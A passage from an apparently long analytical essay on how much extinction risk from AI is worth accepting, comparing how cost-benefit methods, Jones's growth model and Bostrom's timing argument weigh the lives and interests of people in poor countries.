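Replacing the value assigned to each person's life with the average raises the carbon cost, because climate deaths are concentrated in countries where the values are low. It doesn't change the risk cutoff for extinction, because if everyone dies, the average value times the number of people equals the original total. The sharpest dispute of 1995 therefore doesn't matter for extinction risk unless the common value is set above the average, as the delegates in Geneva wanted.

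The equity weights also leave the cutoff unchanged here, because everyone gains the same percentage and values life at the same multiple of consumption. Each person individually would accept a risk of up to 0.17%. If the rich person instead received the whole $560, the cutoff would stay at 0.17% whether lives were valued at people's own values or at their average, but would fall to about 0.02% with the equity weights.

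### Whose trade-offs should count

The strongest reason to use people's own willingness to pay is that it respects how they would choose between safety and other needs. Suppose a safety program would cost each poor person $100 a year and reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $60 a year to someone who values a year of life at $24,000. If a year of everyone's life is valued at $67,200, the reduction appears to be worth $168, so the program passes the cost-benefit test. But it takes $100 from people who would rather spend it on food, medicine or school fees. Someone who wanted to help them could do more good by giving them the $100.

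This is a good argument about how to spend poor people's money, but a weaker one for leaving their deaths unweighted when someone else imposes the risk. It compares two uses of one person's income, not one person's loss with another's gain. Weighting willingness to pay also preserves the original trade-off. At η = 1.4, the poor person's weight turns the $60 into about $1,500 and the $100 into about $2,500, so the program still fails.

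The remaining argument for the unweighted method is the compensation test, but Bressler points out a technical problem. The EPA adjusted incomes for local prices, which are lower in poor countries. Adjusted dollars are a sensible measure of what people can buy, but nobody can hand them over as compensation. A policy can therefore pass the test in adjusted dollars even though the winners couldn't compensate the losers.

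Any compensation for extinction would have to be paid before the catastrophe. A country that exposed the world to a 0.1% risk could pay each poor person $24 a year for it, which is the risk multiplied by the $24,000 value of a year of life. At a risk this small, the amount people would pay to avoid it is nearly the same as the amount they would demand to accept it. The gap between the two amounts, which Meyer and Cooper emphasized, widens as the risk grows. On the utility curve from the original two-country example, a person on $4,000 a year would give up about 31% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction, but would need about 51% more consumption to accept one. Countries that never chose to build the technology have a reasonable claim to the higher figure.

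Governments already use a common value for their own citizens, and poor countries would accept one. The veto in Geneva suggests that an international agreement on AI risk would be hard to sustain if an official table valued some people's deaths at a fifteenth of others'. A common value also needs no estimate of η. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, prefer a common value to unweighted willingness to pay because it amounts to weighting deaths by income. They rank it below full weighting because it leaves all other gains and losses in unweighted dollars.

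That inconsistency can lead an analyst to reject a project that everyone affected would accept. If the 1% gain comes with a 0.1% risk of extinction, the rich person gains $400 a year and bears a risk worth $240, while each of the four poor people gains $40 and bears a risk worth $24. All five would choose to go ahead. But if the analyst values every life at $240,000, the total risk is worth $1,200 against a gain of $560, and the project fails. Campaigners who want to protect poor people by raising the value assigned to their lives could therefore deny them something they would choose.

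Weighting everything avoids this problem and allows comparisons between people, which is why Bressler and Heal consider it the best method. Its weakness is that the relative value of lives depends on the gap between e and η, two numbers that economists estimate separately and with much uncertainty. An analyst who believes lives should count equally can set η equal to e, as the 1995 chapter did implicitly. With both at 1, all five lives are worth $240,000 a year in the rich person's dollars, the same as under the campaigners' rule, but the 1% gain is now worth $2,000 instead of $560, and the cutoff returns to 0.17%. The high common value that developing countries asked for in 1995 is therefore defensible if the analyst also weights the income poor people stand to gain.

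## Jones's growth-versus-extinction model applied to poor countries

A 1% rise in everyone's income is a small reward for risking extinction, and forecasts for AI are far higher. Jones designed *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper, to analyze much larger gains. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published it as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. The results describe the average American. Applying the same utility curve to a poor country's income suggests how much more risk poorer people might accept, but the curve stops making sense at low enough incomes.

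### Choosing how long to run the AI

Jones adds a constant, ū, to the utility curve that underlies equity weights:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here γ is the η of the earlier sections, and death again has a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption, so without ū nobody's life would be better than death. Utility also can't exceed ū in that case, because the second term approaches zero as consumption grows. Jones sets the average American's consumption to 1 and picks ū so that this person values a year of life at six years' consumption. That makes ū equal to 6 with logarithmic utility, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

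A planner then decides how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g and brings a probability δ of extinction. To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so that T years of use multiply consumption by e^(gT) and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). By the rule given earlier, another year is worthwhile as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

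As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and need extra income less. The planner stops when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10 if growth (g) is 10% a year and the risk (δ) is 1% a year.

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so it rises from 6 to 10 only once consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 much sooner. Jones chose the 1% risk only as an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, the limit falls to 5. Americans already value a year of life at 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

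### A single decision, with longer lives as part of the prize

In a second version of the model, Jones has the planner decide once whether to adopt AI for good. Adoption carries an immediate one-time risk of extinction, and the survivors enjoy faster growth forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner also discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births. These are the highest one-time risks that the planner would accept:

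| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because the average American already has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a planner who used it would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and points out that much of economics assumes a γ above 1 anyway.

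Halving mortality changes the answer far more. In the model it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling on utility limits the gain from extra income, but an extra year of life adds a full year's utility, the same amount that a year lost to extinction takes away. The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people. The total value of a steady stream of utility is its yearly amount divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving mortality cuts that sum from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the total by a third, and a 25% risk of extinction cancels the gain. Most of the 29% at γ = 2 therefore comes from longer lives, and that part would be the same at any income.

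Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the extinction risk the planner accepts. When Jones reduces the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the medical gains, since more future is at stake. With the medical gains, it rises from 30% to 91%, partly because births continue at the same rate and the population grows. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tested how much the result depends on valuing each additional person equally. With AI raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepted a 52% risk. When the value of additional people fell as the population grew, the planner accepted as little as 8%.

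### Why poorer people would accept more risk

Jones briefly notes that people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, would be more willing than the average American to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption benefits them more. Rich people and very risk-averse people would be much less willing. Jones likewise said in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the United States may not be the country most willing to take the risk.

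The formula for infinite consumption without medical gains shows how this works:

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)

Here v is the value of a year of life at present consumption, g₀ is growth without AI, and r is the discount rate plus the death rate. At γ = 2, the second fraction is one half, because g₀ and r are both 2%. For the average American, v is 6, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. At half that consumption, v is 7 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.5, and the cutoff doubles to 14.3%. The next table extends the calculation to lower incomes, assuming that everyone gets the same growth and that each person decides only for themselves and people like them.

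| Consumption today | Log utility, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, infinite consumption | γ = 3, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| $20,000 | 39% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 42% | 21% | 29% | 41% |
| $4,000 | 46% | 62.5% | 71% | no limit |

With logarithmic utility, income makes only a modest difference. At γ = 2, someone on $4,000 a year would accept ten times as much risk as the average American in exchange for infinite consumption. At γ = 3, the formula puts that person's cutoff above 100%, which can't be right because the cutoff is a probability.

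Medical gains narrow the gap. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 29% for someone on $40,000 and 33% for someone on $20,000.

A poorer person accepts more risk for two reasons. With logarithmic utility, someone on $40,000 a year would accept a 0.4% risk of extinction to gain $1,000 a year, and someone on $4,000 would accept 5.7%. The first reason is that the poorer person gets about nine times as much utility from the $1,000, which is the usual argument for equity weights. The second is that this utility function also implies the poorer person would lose only about two-thirds as much utility by dying, which is harder to accept as a basis for policy.

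Both reasons assume that the poor person gets the money. Jones's remark about countries depends on AI greatly raising living standards in poorer nations. The people deciding may also see risk differently from everyone else. In the Stanford article, Jones worried that the entrepreneurs designing AI might be more willing to gamble than the average person.

### What a poor person's survival counts for

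A utilitarian planner values a year of anyone's life at u(c). In the two-country world with logarithmic utility, u(c) is 6 for the rich person and 3.7 for each poor person, so a year of a poor person's life counts for about 62% as much as a year of a rich person's. In unweighted money, it counts for 6% as much ($14,800 against $240,000).

So the model counts poorer people's survival for less, but by far less than unweighted cost-benefit analysis does. Equity weights can't close the remaining gap. At η = 1, the poor person's weight of 10 turns $14,800 into $148,000, which is again 62% of $240,000. The gap remains because the model assumes that a year lived on $4,000 contains less well-being than a year lived on $40,000.

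The gap can be much wider between real countries. In the appendix to *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) calculated the value of life at age 40 in 13 countries, using a logarithmic curve fitted to an American value of $6 million. Measured in years of local consumption, the value was 170 in the United States, 118 in Mexico, 53 in India and 13 in Malawi. With logarithmic utility these multiples also measure the utility at stake, so an Indian's remaining life would count for about 31% of an American's and a Malawian's for about 7%. These values were calculated from the curve and data on mortality and leisure, not observed, and the Malawian figure is the furthest from the American value used to fit the curve.

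Whether benefits are measured in utility or money matters most when AI's benefits are medical. Suppose AI halves mortality, as in Jones's model, in one or both countries and leaves everyone's consumption unchanged.

| Who lives longer | Risk cutoff, counting utility | Risk cutoff, counting unweighted dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 25% | 25% |
| Rich country only | 9% | 21% |
| Poor country only | 19% | 6% |

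If benefits are measured in unweighted dollars, longer lives for one rich person justify more than three times as much extinction risk as longer lives for four poor people. The four poor people's longer lives justify more risk when benefits are measured in utility, even though a year of a poor person's life still gets less than full value.

### Where the American curve breaks down

The 62% figure depends on logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, the rich person's utility is 7 − 1, or 6, but each poor person's is 7 − 10, or −3, which implies that the poor would be better off dead. Total utility for the five people is 6 − 12, or −6, while extinction scores zero, so an AI that did nothing except kill everyone would pass the test.

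Jones makes no such claim. The paper fits each curve to the average American and reports results for that person. The absurd total appears only when someone extends the curve to incomes a tenth as large. How far it can safely go depends on γ:

| γ | Consumption at which utility reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | about $100 |
| 1.4 | about $1,900 |
| 2 | about $5,700 |
| 3 | about $11,100 |

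OMB's suggested value of 1.4 leaves a person on $4,000 above zero, but not someone on $1,500.

Economic growth can hide the problem. If consumption rises by 2% a year forever, a person on $4,000 passes the $5,700 line after about 18 years, and the discounted total for them and their successors is positive. The earlier table therefore gives this person a cutoff of 71% at γ = 2 rather than an impossible number. That cutoff is so high largely because the curve assigns negative value to their next 18 years. A planner who adds up both countries on the same assumptions accepts a 59% chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, compared with 7% for the rich country alone. At γ = 3 the total is negative even with growth.

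Jones and Klenow acknowledged that some of their parameter values gave negative utility to some people in the poorest countries, which might understate welfare there. They also pointed out that a person can have bad years and still have a life worth living overall. They suggested measuring the curve's error by comparing it with direct estimates from poor countries. One estimate they cited, based on families' choices about clean water in rural Kenya, implied a very low but positive value of $769 to $3,006 for preventing a child's death.

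Surveys don't support the negative values either. In a 2019 survey listed in a table from the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, 70 people in Ghana and Kenya put the point at which life becomes worse than dying at 0.56 on a ladder from 0 to 10. The sample is tiny and the ladder isn't tied to dollar incomes, but the result gives little reason to think that an ordinary low income makes life not worth living.

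The trouble starts well above the zero line. On any of these curves, the income elasticity of the value of life is

e = γ + 1/v

At American incomes, e is therefore about 1.2 with logarithmic utility, 2.2 at γ = 2 and 3.2 at γ = 3. The reviews that Bressler cites put e at 1. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* (Fleurbaey and Ponthiere, 2022) quotes a rule of thumb from a survey of empirical studies that is consistent with e = 1, in which the value of a life is about 120 to 180 times a country's output per person, whether the country is rich or poor. With γ = 2, the value of a life falls much faster than income and eventually becomes negative.

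Logarithmic utility fits the evidence from poorer countries reasonably well, but it implies that almost any risk is acceptable for a large enough gain. A γ of 2 or more gives limits on acceptable risk that look sensible for Americans, but it fails for much of the world's population.

### Later models with unequal people

Few economists seem to have applied the model to poor countries. By mid-2026, IDEAS, an index of economics research, listed fewer than 20 works that cite Jones's paper, and none of their titles mentions differences between countries. Jones treats the risk as a single event, while Growiec and Prettner add the possibility that an AI seems safe at first and causes extinction later. But their AI or planner still maximizes a measure of welfare based on one path of consumption for all of humanity.

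Chen's (2026) model in *Hedging the Singularity* does include inequality, but only within one economy. It divides consumption between a typical household and the owners of private AI companies, whose stock the household can't buy. In the main example, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, which leaves the household 25% poorer. In a variant where breakthroughs can be good or bad, the household can block AI by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. A very risk-averse household blocks AI even when a breakthrough has a 70% chance of raising its share. If the household could buy stock in the private companies, it would let AI go ahead.

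The paper is unreliable on extinction, however. AI agents wrote almost all of it from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that the result about blocking AI holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk. The utility curve may be part of the reason. It has no ū, and the model sets the utility of extinction at zero, so every living person has negative utility. The error that occurs in Jones's curve at $4,000 a year therefore occurs here at every income.

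### Repairing the curve

Several methods avoid the curve's implication that poor people's lives are worthless, but they give very different answers. The table shows the risk worth taking under each method if AI raised everyone's consumption by 1%, in the two-country world with γ = 2 and incomes otherwise constant.

| Repair | Poor person's year of life as a share of the rich person's | Risk cutoff |
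|---|---|---|
| None | −50% | no limit |
| A separate ū for each country | 1,000% | 0.17% |
| A straight line at low incomes | 20% | 0.54% |
| The same value of survival for everyone | 100% | 1.4% |
| A larger ū for everyone | 25% | 1.7% |
| Logarithmic utility up to American consumption | 62% | 0.24% |

The most obvious fix is to refit ū in each country. If people on $4,000 also value a year of life at six times their consumption, their ū is 70 and their utility is 60. Everyone then has the same cutoff, so Jones's prediction that poorer people would accept more risk for the same growth disappears. That prediction depends on v rising with income, which the evidence for an e of 1 contradicts.

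But with separate constants, a poor person's life counts for ten times a rich person's, and the difference remains if the poor person becomes rich. On $40,000 a year, they would have a utility of 69, while their neighbour from the rich country has 6. Separate constants therefore violate Fleurbaey and Ponthiere's assumption that a given life has the same value in whichever country someone lives it.

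A floor on utility keeps a single utility curve for everyone. In the crudest version, nobody's utility can fall below some small positive number. With the floor at 0.6, a tenth of the rich person's utility, a person on $4,000 would gain nothing from an extra $2,000, because they would still be on the floor. The poorest people would therefore have an equity weight of zero, which defeats the purpose of having weights.

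A better floor follows from a point Jones takes from the economist Sherwin Rosen. People would give up at least a year's consumption to be alive for the year, since otherwise they wouldn't be there to consume it. So v shouldn't fall below 1, but at γ = 2 it does for incomes below about $11,400 a year. Replacing the curve below that income with a straight line down to zero keeps v at exactly 1 there, but it also makes an extra dollar worth the same to a person on $1,000 as to one on $10,000.

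Governments and campaigners might prefer one common value of survival. In the table, a year of life counts as 6 for everybody, and gains in consumption are added to that. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere examine the underlying principle, which they call universality. It holds that an extra year of life has the same value regardless of the quality of that year or of the life it extends. An extra year in Ghana would therefore be worth the same at Ghana's standard of living as at the American standard, but a better year surely makes for a better life. Two weaker versions of the principle avoid this contradiction, but they make it irrelevant how extra years of life are distributed among people.

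The same difficulty appears with AI. Giving a year of life the same value at every level of consumption implies that making people richer achieves nothing, so no risk is worth taking for it. If consumption matters, the value of survival must change with income.

*Respecting equality in economic option appraisal* proposes a different kind of equality that doesn't require a utility curve. It gives the same value to the same change in anyone's life expectancy, and measures every other gain by how much of their lifetime the person would give up for it. For small gains, the planner's cutoff is then the average of everyone's own cutoffs. With the valuations from the original two-country example, the rich person would accept a 0.17% risk for a 1% gain and each poor person would accept 0.27%, so the planner accepts 0.25%. This respects what people would choose, but those who place little value on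 their own survival raise the average. Someone who values a year of life at half a year's consumption would accept a 2% risk for the same gain.

Fleurbaey and Ponthiere allow for the possibility that the value of a year of life has two parts, one for being alive and another for how well the person lives. In Jones's curve, adding a separate value for being alive amounts to a larger ū. Raising ū from 7 to 13 gives a person on $4,000 a utility of 3, but it also doubles the average American's value of a year of life to $480,000. A planner could defend that as a judgment that people's spending understates what being alive is worth, but it would mean overruling the choices of rich and poor alike.

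The least damaging repair seems to be to join two of Jones's own utility curves. The logarithmic curve and the γ = 2 curve have the same height and slope at American consumption, so they join smoothly there. Below $40,000 a year, utility is logarithmic, and e stays between about 1.2 and 1.3 for the incomes in the example. Above it, γ is 2 and utility levels off at 7, so even infinite consumption justifies only a limited risk. If incomes would otherwise stay constant, the rich person would accept a 14% risk for infinite consumption, and each poor person would accept 47%. A planner adding up their utilities would accept 41%. About two-thirds of the total gain comes from raising the poor to today's American level, and the rest comes from consumption above that level.

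That still counts a poor person's survival as 62% of a rich person's. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere argue that an evaluator can accept that the value of a year of life depends on its quality and still give priority to people whose quality of life is lowest. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) finds that reducing a risk of death is worth more for richer people even under utilitarianism, but not necessarily under prioritarianism.

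Suppose a rich person and a poor person have each lived 40 years and would otherwise live 30 more, and the planner judges their lives as a whole. With an inequality aversion of 0.5, the poor person's 30 years count for 78% as much as the rich person's. At 1 they count equally, and at 2 the poor person's years count for 62% more. An inequality aversion of 1 is the moderate value in Adler's example, so lives can count equally on fairly ordinary moral assumptions, even though the rich person's life is going better by the utility curve.

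## Bostrom's argument that priority for the worse off favours faster AI

In Jones's model, poorer people would accept more risk from AI because extra income would help them more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking mainly at length of life. Bostrom expects superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people, to bring medicine that stops ageing. Anyone who dies before then misses it, so waiting for safer AI is worst for people with little time left. He infers that a planner who gives priority to the worse off should probably launch sooner than one who weights everyone's well-being equally.

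### A choice between 40 years and 1,400

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Excluding people not yet born removes a disproportionate number of Africans from the losses attributed to extinction, because Africa has 19% of the world's people but 36% of its births, according to the 2026 figures in *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, INED.

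The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy as long as

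(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom has warned against treating 97% as an acceptable risk. In the LessWrong thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied to a critic that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it ignores distribution and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. The model also treats a 97% risk to everyone as the same as killing 97% of people for certain. The paper also presents more elaborate models, but Bostrom doesn't think they support any particular policy by themselves.

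### The steps of the argument

The section on distribution contains no calculations. Its argument runs roughly as follows, with the first step mostly left implicit:

1. If AI succeeds, the people now alive get much longer and better lives.
2. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose in a catastrophe, because their lives without AI would be shorter or harder.
3. They also have more to gain from success.
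4. The sick and the old can't wait long for safer AI, because many of them would die first.
5. The best launch date for these groups is therefore earlier than for people who are young, healthy and comfortable.
6. A benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.
7. A planner who accepts step 6 should therefore launch earlier than one who gives everyone's well-being equal weight.

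Steps 2 to 5 follow fairly directly from Bostrom's first timing model, in which safety research gradually lowers the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

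Bostrom applies the formula to the average person. The table applies it to people with different numbers of years left to live, assuming that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last two columns also assume a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success.

| Years left without AI | Risk limit if success gives 1,400 years | Risk limit if success adds 20 years | Best delay, 20% risk today | Best delay, 50% risk today |
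|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% | none | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 96% | 25% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |

When success brings 1,400 years of life, the risk limits are nearly the same for everyone, because even 60 years is little in comparison. People disagree much more about timing. At a 50% risk, someone with 10 years left would wait four months, while someone with 60 would wait more than 12 years.

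Poverty raises the risk limit by lowering the quality of a person's present life. Suppose success adds 20 years to a 40-year life expectancy and gives everyone the same high standard of living. The risk limit is then 33% for someone who already lives at that standard and 67% for someone whose present years are half as good.

A two-person example illustrates step 7. One person has 10 years left, the other has 60, and the risk today is 50%. The delay that maximizes their total expected years of life is about 4.2 years. Doubling the weight on the person with 10 years left shortens it to about 2.4 years.

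Bostrom distinguishes this extra weight from the greater benefit that a short-lived person may get from each added year. Adler similarly distinguishes two reasons for giving more weight to a poor person's dollar.

### Whether people in poor countries have less time left

The argument would be stronger if poor people also had fewer years left to live. Poor countries have younger populations, which might give their people more reason to wait, but Bostrom rejects this objection. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. Averaging the remaining years of everyone alive narrows the gap, but Bostrom says that people in the poorest countries still have fewer years left.

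The figure of 25 years is conservative. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which uses the medium projections in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts life expectancy at 86.7 years in Monaco and 55.0 in Nigeria, a gap of almost 32 years.

The claim about remaining years looks doubtful. Bostrom estimates the world average as life expectancy minus median age, and the same method gives the opposite ranking for at least one pair of large countries, with more years left in the Democratic Republic of the Congo than in Japan. The median age is 16.9 in the Congo and 50.4 in Japan, according to the statistics site GeoRank. Japan would have only 36.3 years left even if its life expectancy were as high as Monaco's, the highest in the world, while the Congo would have 38.1 even if its life expectancy were as low as Nigeria's, the lowest.

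A proper comparison would use death rates at every age. The main flaw in this shortcut probably understates Congo's lead, because people who have survived childhood can expect to reach an older age than a newborn can, and the difference is largest where many infants die. Infant mortality is 41.9 per 1,000 births in Africa and 3.2 in Europe, according to INED.

The risk of dying during a short delay also counts against Bostrom's argument. In 2026, the annual death rate is about 7.5 per 1,000 people in Africa and 11.4 per 1,000 in Europe. Europe's rate is higher because its population is older, with 21.4% aged 65 or over, compared with 3.8% in Africa. A larger share of Europeans than of Africans would therefore die during a one-year pause and miss the chance to receive the new medicine.

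This weakens only one part of Bostrom's argument. A few years' difference in remaining life expectancy has a modest effect in the model. At a 50% risk today, having 45 years left instead of 40 lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 10.3. Poor people could still prefer an earlier launch because their lives are harder, and people in poor countries still have shorter lives overall. But the current figures give little reason to think that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one.

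### What counts as a short life

A prioritarian also has to decide whether length of life affects how badly off someone is. Bostrom considers four ways to measure this, some of which favour an earlier launch and some a later one.

| Measure | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
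| Total years, past and future | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full" life of about 70 years | People who may die before 70 | Later |

The best delay depends on whether the worse off are those with fewer years left or those who have lived fewer years. In the two-person example, doubling the weight on the person with 10 years left shortened the best delay to 2.4 years. If the other person is younger and priority goes to whoever has lived fewer years, doubling the younger person's weight instead lengthens the best delay to about 6.8 years.

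Bostrom rejects years already lived as a measure of who is worse off. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because the 20-year-old has lived longer so far. Total years of life fits this case better, because both would live 30 years without the treatment.

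In rich countries, giving priority to people with fewer expected total years of life favours an earlier launch. If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, children can expect longer lives than people now aged about 80, who have missed much of the progress. The pattern is less regular in poor countries. Newborns there have low expected totals because many die young, while young adults have higher ones because they have already survived the dangerous years. Bostrom doesn't work out the overall effect in poor countries. Between countries, though, this measure clearly gives extra weight to places where lives are short.

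The last measure gives little weight to years of life beyond about 70. It favours a later launch because very long lives add much less to the potential gain, while young people risk losing years they still need. Bostrom thinks the measure appeals to people because they confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently still valued more time, even in poor health.

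Bostrom doesn't discuss what a full cup implies across countries. Life expectancy at birth in Nigeria is 55, so a newborn there falls at least 15 years short of 70 on average. If success guaranteed everyone 70 years, gaining those years would alone justify a risk of at least 21% for that child. A newborn in Monaco would gain almost no years of life. By this measure, most of AI's remaining medical benefit would therefore go to poor countries, where ordinary health aid could provide some of it without the risk.

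### Whether success reaches poor people

All of this depends on step 1. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, and that the people who launch it might gain disproportionate profits. But he treats who benefits as outside the scope of the paper, which is about when to launch.

Without that premise, the argument fails at step 3 for anyone the gains don't reach. A poor person in that position may still have less to lose, but has nothing to gain. Step 4 no longer applies either, because an early launch can't save someone who never receives the treatment. Step 5 reverses, because a launch only exposes that person to a risk of death, and every year of delay that makes AI safer is better for them.

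Step 6 is a moral claim and still holds, but it now supports the opposite conclusion. Priority gives extra weight to both a person's losses and their gains, so it can favour speed only if speed is in that person's interest. In the two-person example, suppose the person with 10 years left lives in a poor country and never gets the medicine. The best delay rises from 4.2 years to about 12.8, and doubling that person's weight now lengthens it slightly.

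The argument doesn't require certainty that people would receive the treatment. If someone with 40 years left had a 10% chance of receiving the 1,400-year treatment after a successful launch, their risk limit would be 77%. Even a 1% chance would give a limit of 25%. These figures depend on each of the 1,400 years being worth as much as the first. If the treatment added only 20 years, a 10% chance of receiving it would give a limit below 5%.

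The LessWrong user smith sfu ca objected to the assumption that everyone gets a longer life, listing obstacles such as unequal access to new medicine, capture by elites, exclusion of some countries and slow diffusion. The user imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. That would raise the average life expectancy of 8.3 billion people by about four hours, and the limit in Bostrom's simple test would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. Bostrom's replies in the thread don't address this objection.

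Elsewhere, Bostrom gives some reasons to doubt the premise. He writes in the paper that medical breakthroughs from AI just short of superintelligence would need clinical trials and then time to reach people worldwide. In the thread, he adds that it would be hard for longevity medicine developed without superintelligence to have a global effect if it were expensive. Superintelligence might make treatments much cheaper to produce, but people could still face high prices or lack a working clinic.

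Bostrom also remarks there that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. He makes the point while defending the inclusion of everyone now alive, a broader group than governments usually consider. But if he is right, poor countries can't rely on the governments that control AI to share its benefits.

The commenters disagreed about how those in control would behave. The user cousin_it worried that powerful people could align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which might be worse than death. Another commenter replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, and that even mostly selfish people might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. That reply is the thread's best argument for the premise, but it makes poor people's survival and health depend on the goodwill of a few owners and gives them no claim of their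 own.

### Who may decide for the poor

An early launch could be in poor people's interest even if they would not choose it. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from what would benefit them personally, because they may have other beliefs about the risk or care about their families and future generations. Grandparents might want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, for example, while adult children might want to bring it forward for their parents' sake.

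In the thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected to Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery for a fatal illness. A surgical patient has preferences and can refuse, whereas in Kulveit's view the analysis lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysis can inform that decision regardless of who ought to decide about AI. Bostrom also expected the decision about AI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, which makes it useful to ask how different groups might want to influence them.

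This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open what should happen when the patients disagree, as Bostrom's own account of conflicting interests implies they will. Their disagreement matters because a single operation puts everyone at risk, including those who would refuse it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, accepts that requiring everyone's consent to build superintelligence would amount to a ban, but thinks it should need at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

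Requiring the consent of a worldwide majority would give poor countries far more influence over AI than they have now. According to INED, 78% of people live in Asia and Africa, and 14% in Europe and Northern America. But it wouldn't protect a poor minority that expected to be left out, because the majority could accept the risk on its behalf.

Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may keep postponing the launch while others die. But the decision may instead be made by people who expect large profits from AI, which gives them a reason to launch too soon. Neither group's preferences are good evidence of what a poor person would accept. Asking poor people directly would be better, but they could hardly give informed consent without knowing whether the treatments would reach them.

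## One AI project with its gains divided in four ways

The acceptable risk depends on who would receive the benefits if AI succeeds. The calculation below illustrates the size of this effect in the two-country world. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

As before, one rich person consumes $40,000 a year and four poor people consume $4,000 each. An AI project would permanently raise the world's yearly consumption by $40,000, but it carries a one-off risk, δ, of killing everyone at once. The example leaves out medical gains, which in Jones's model can raise the acceptable risk more than extra income does.

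On the same utility curve as before, 6 + ln c with c in units of $40,000, total utility without the project is

6 + 4 × (6 + ln 0.1) = 6 + 4 × 3.697 = 20.79

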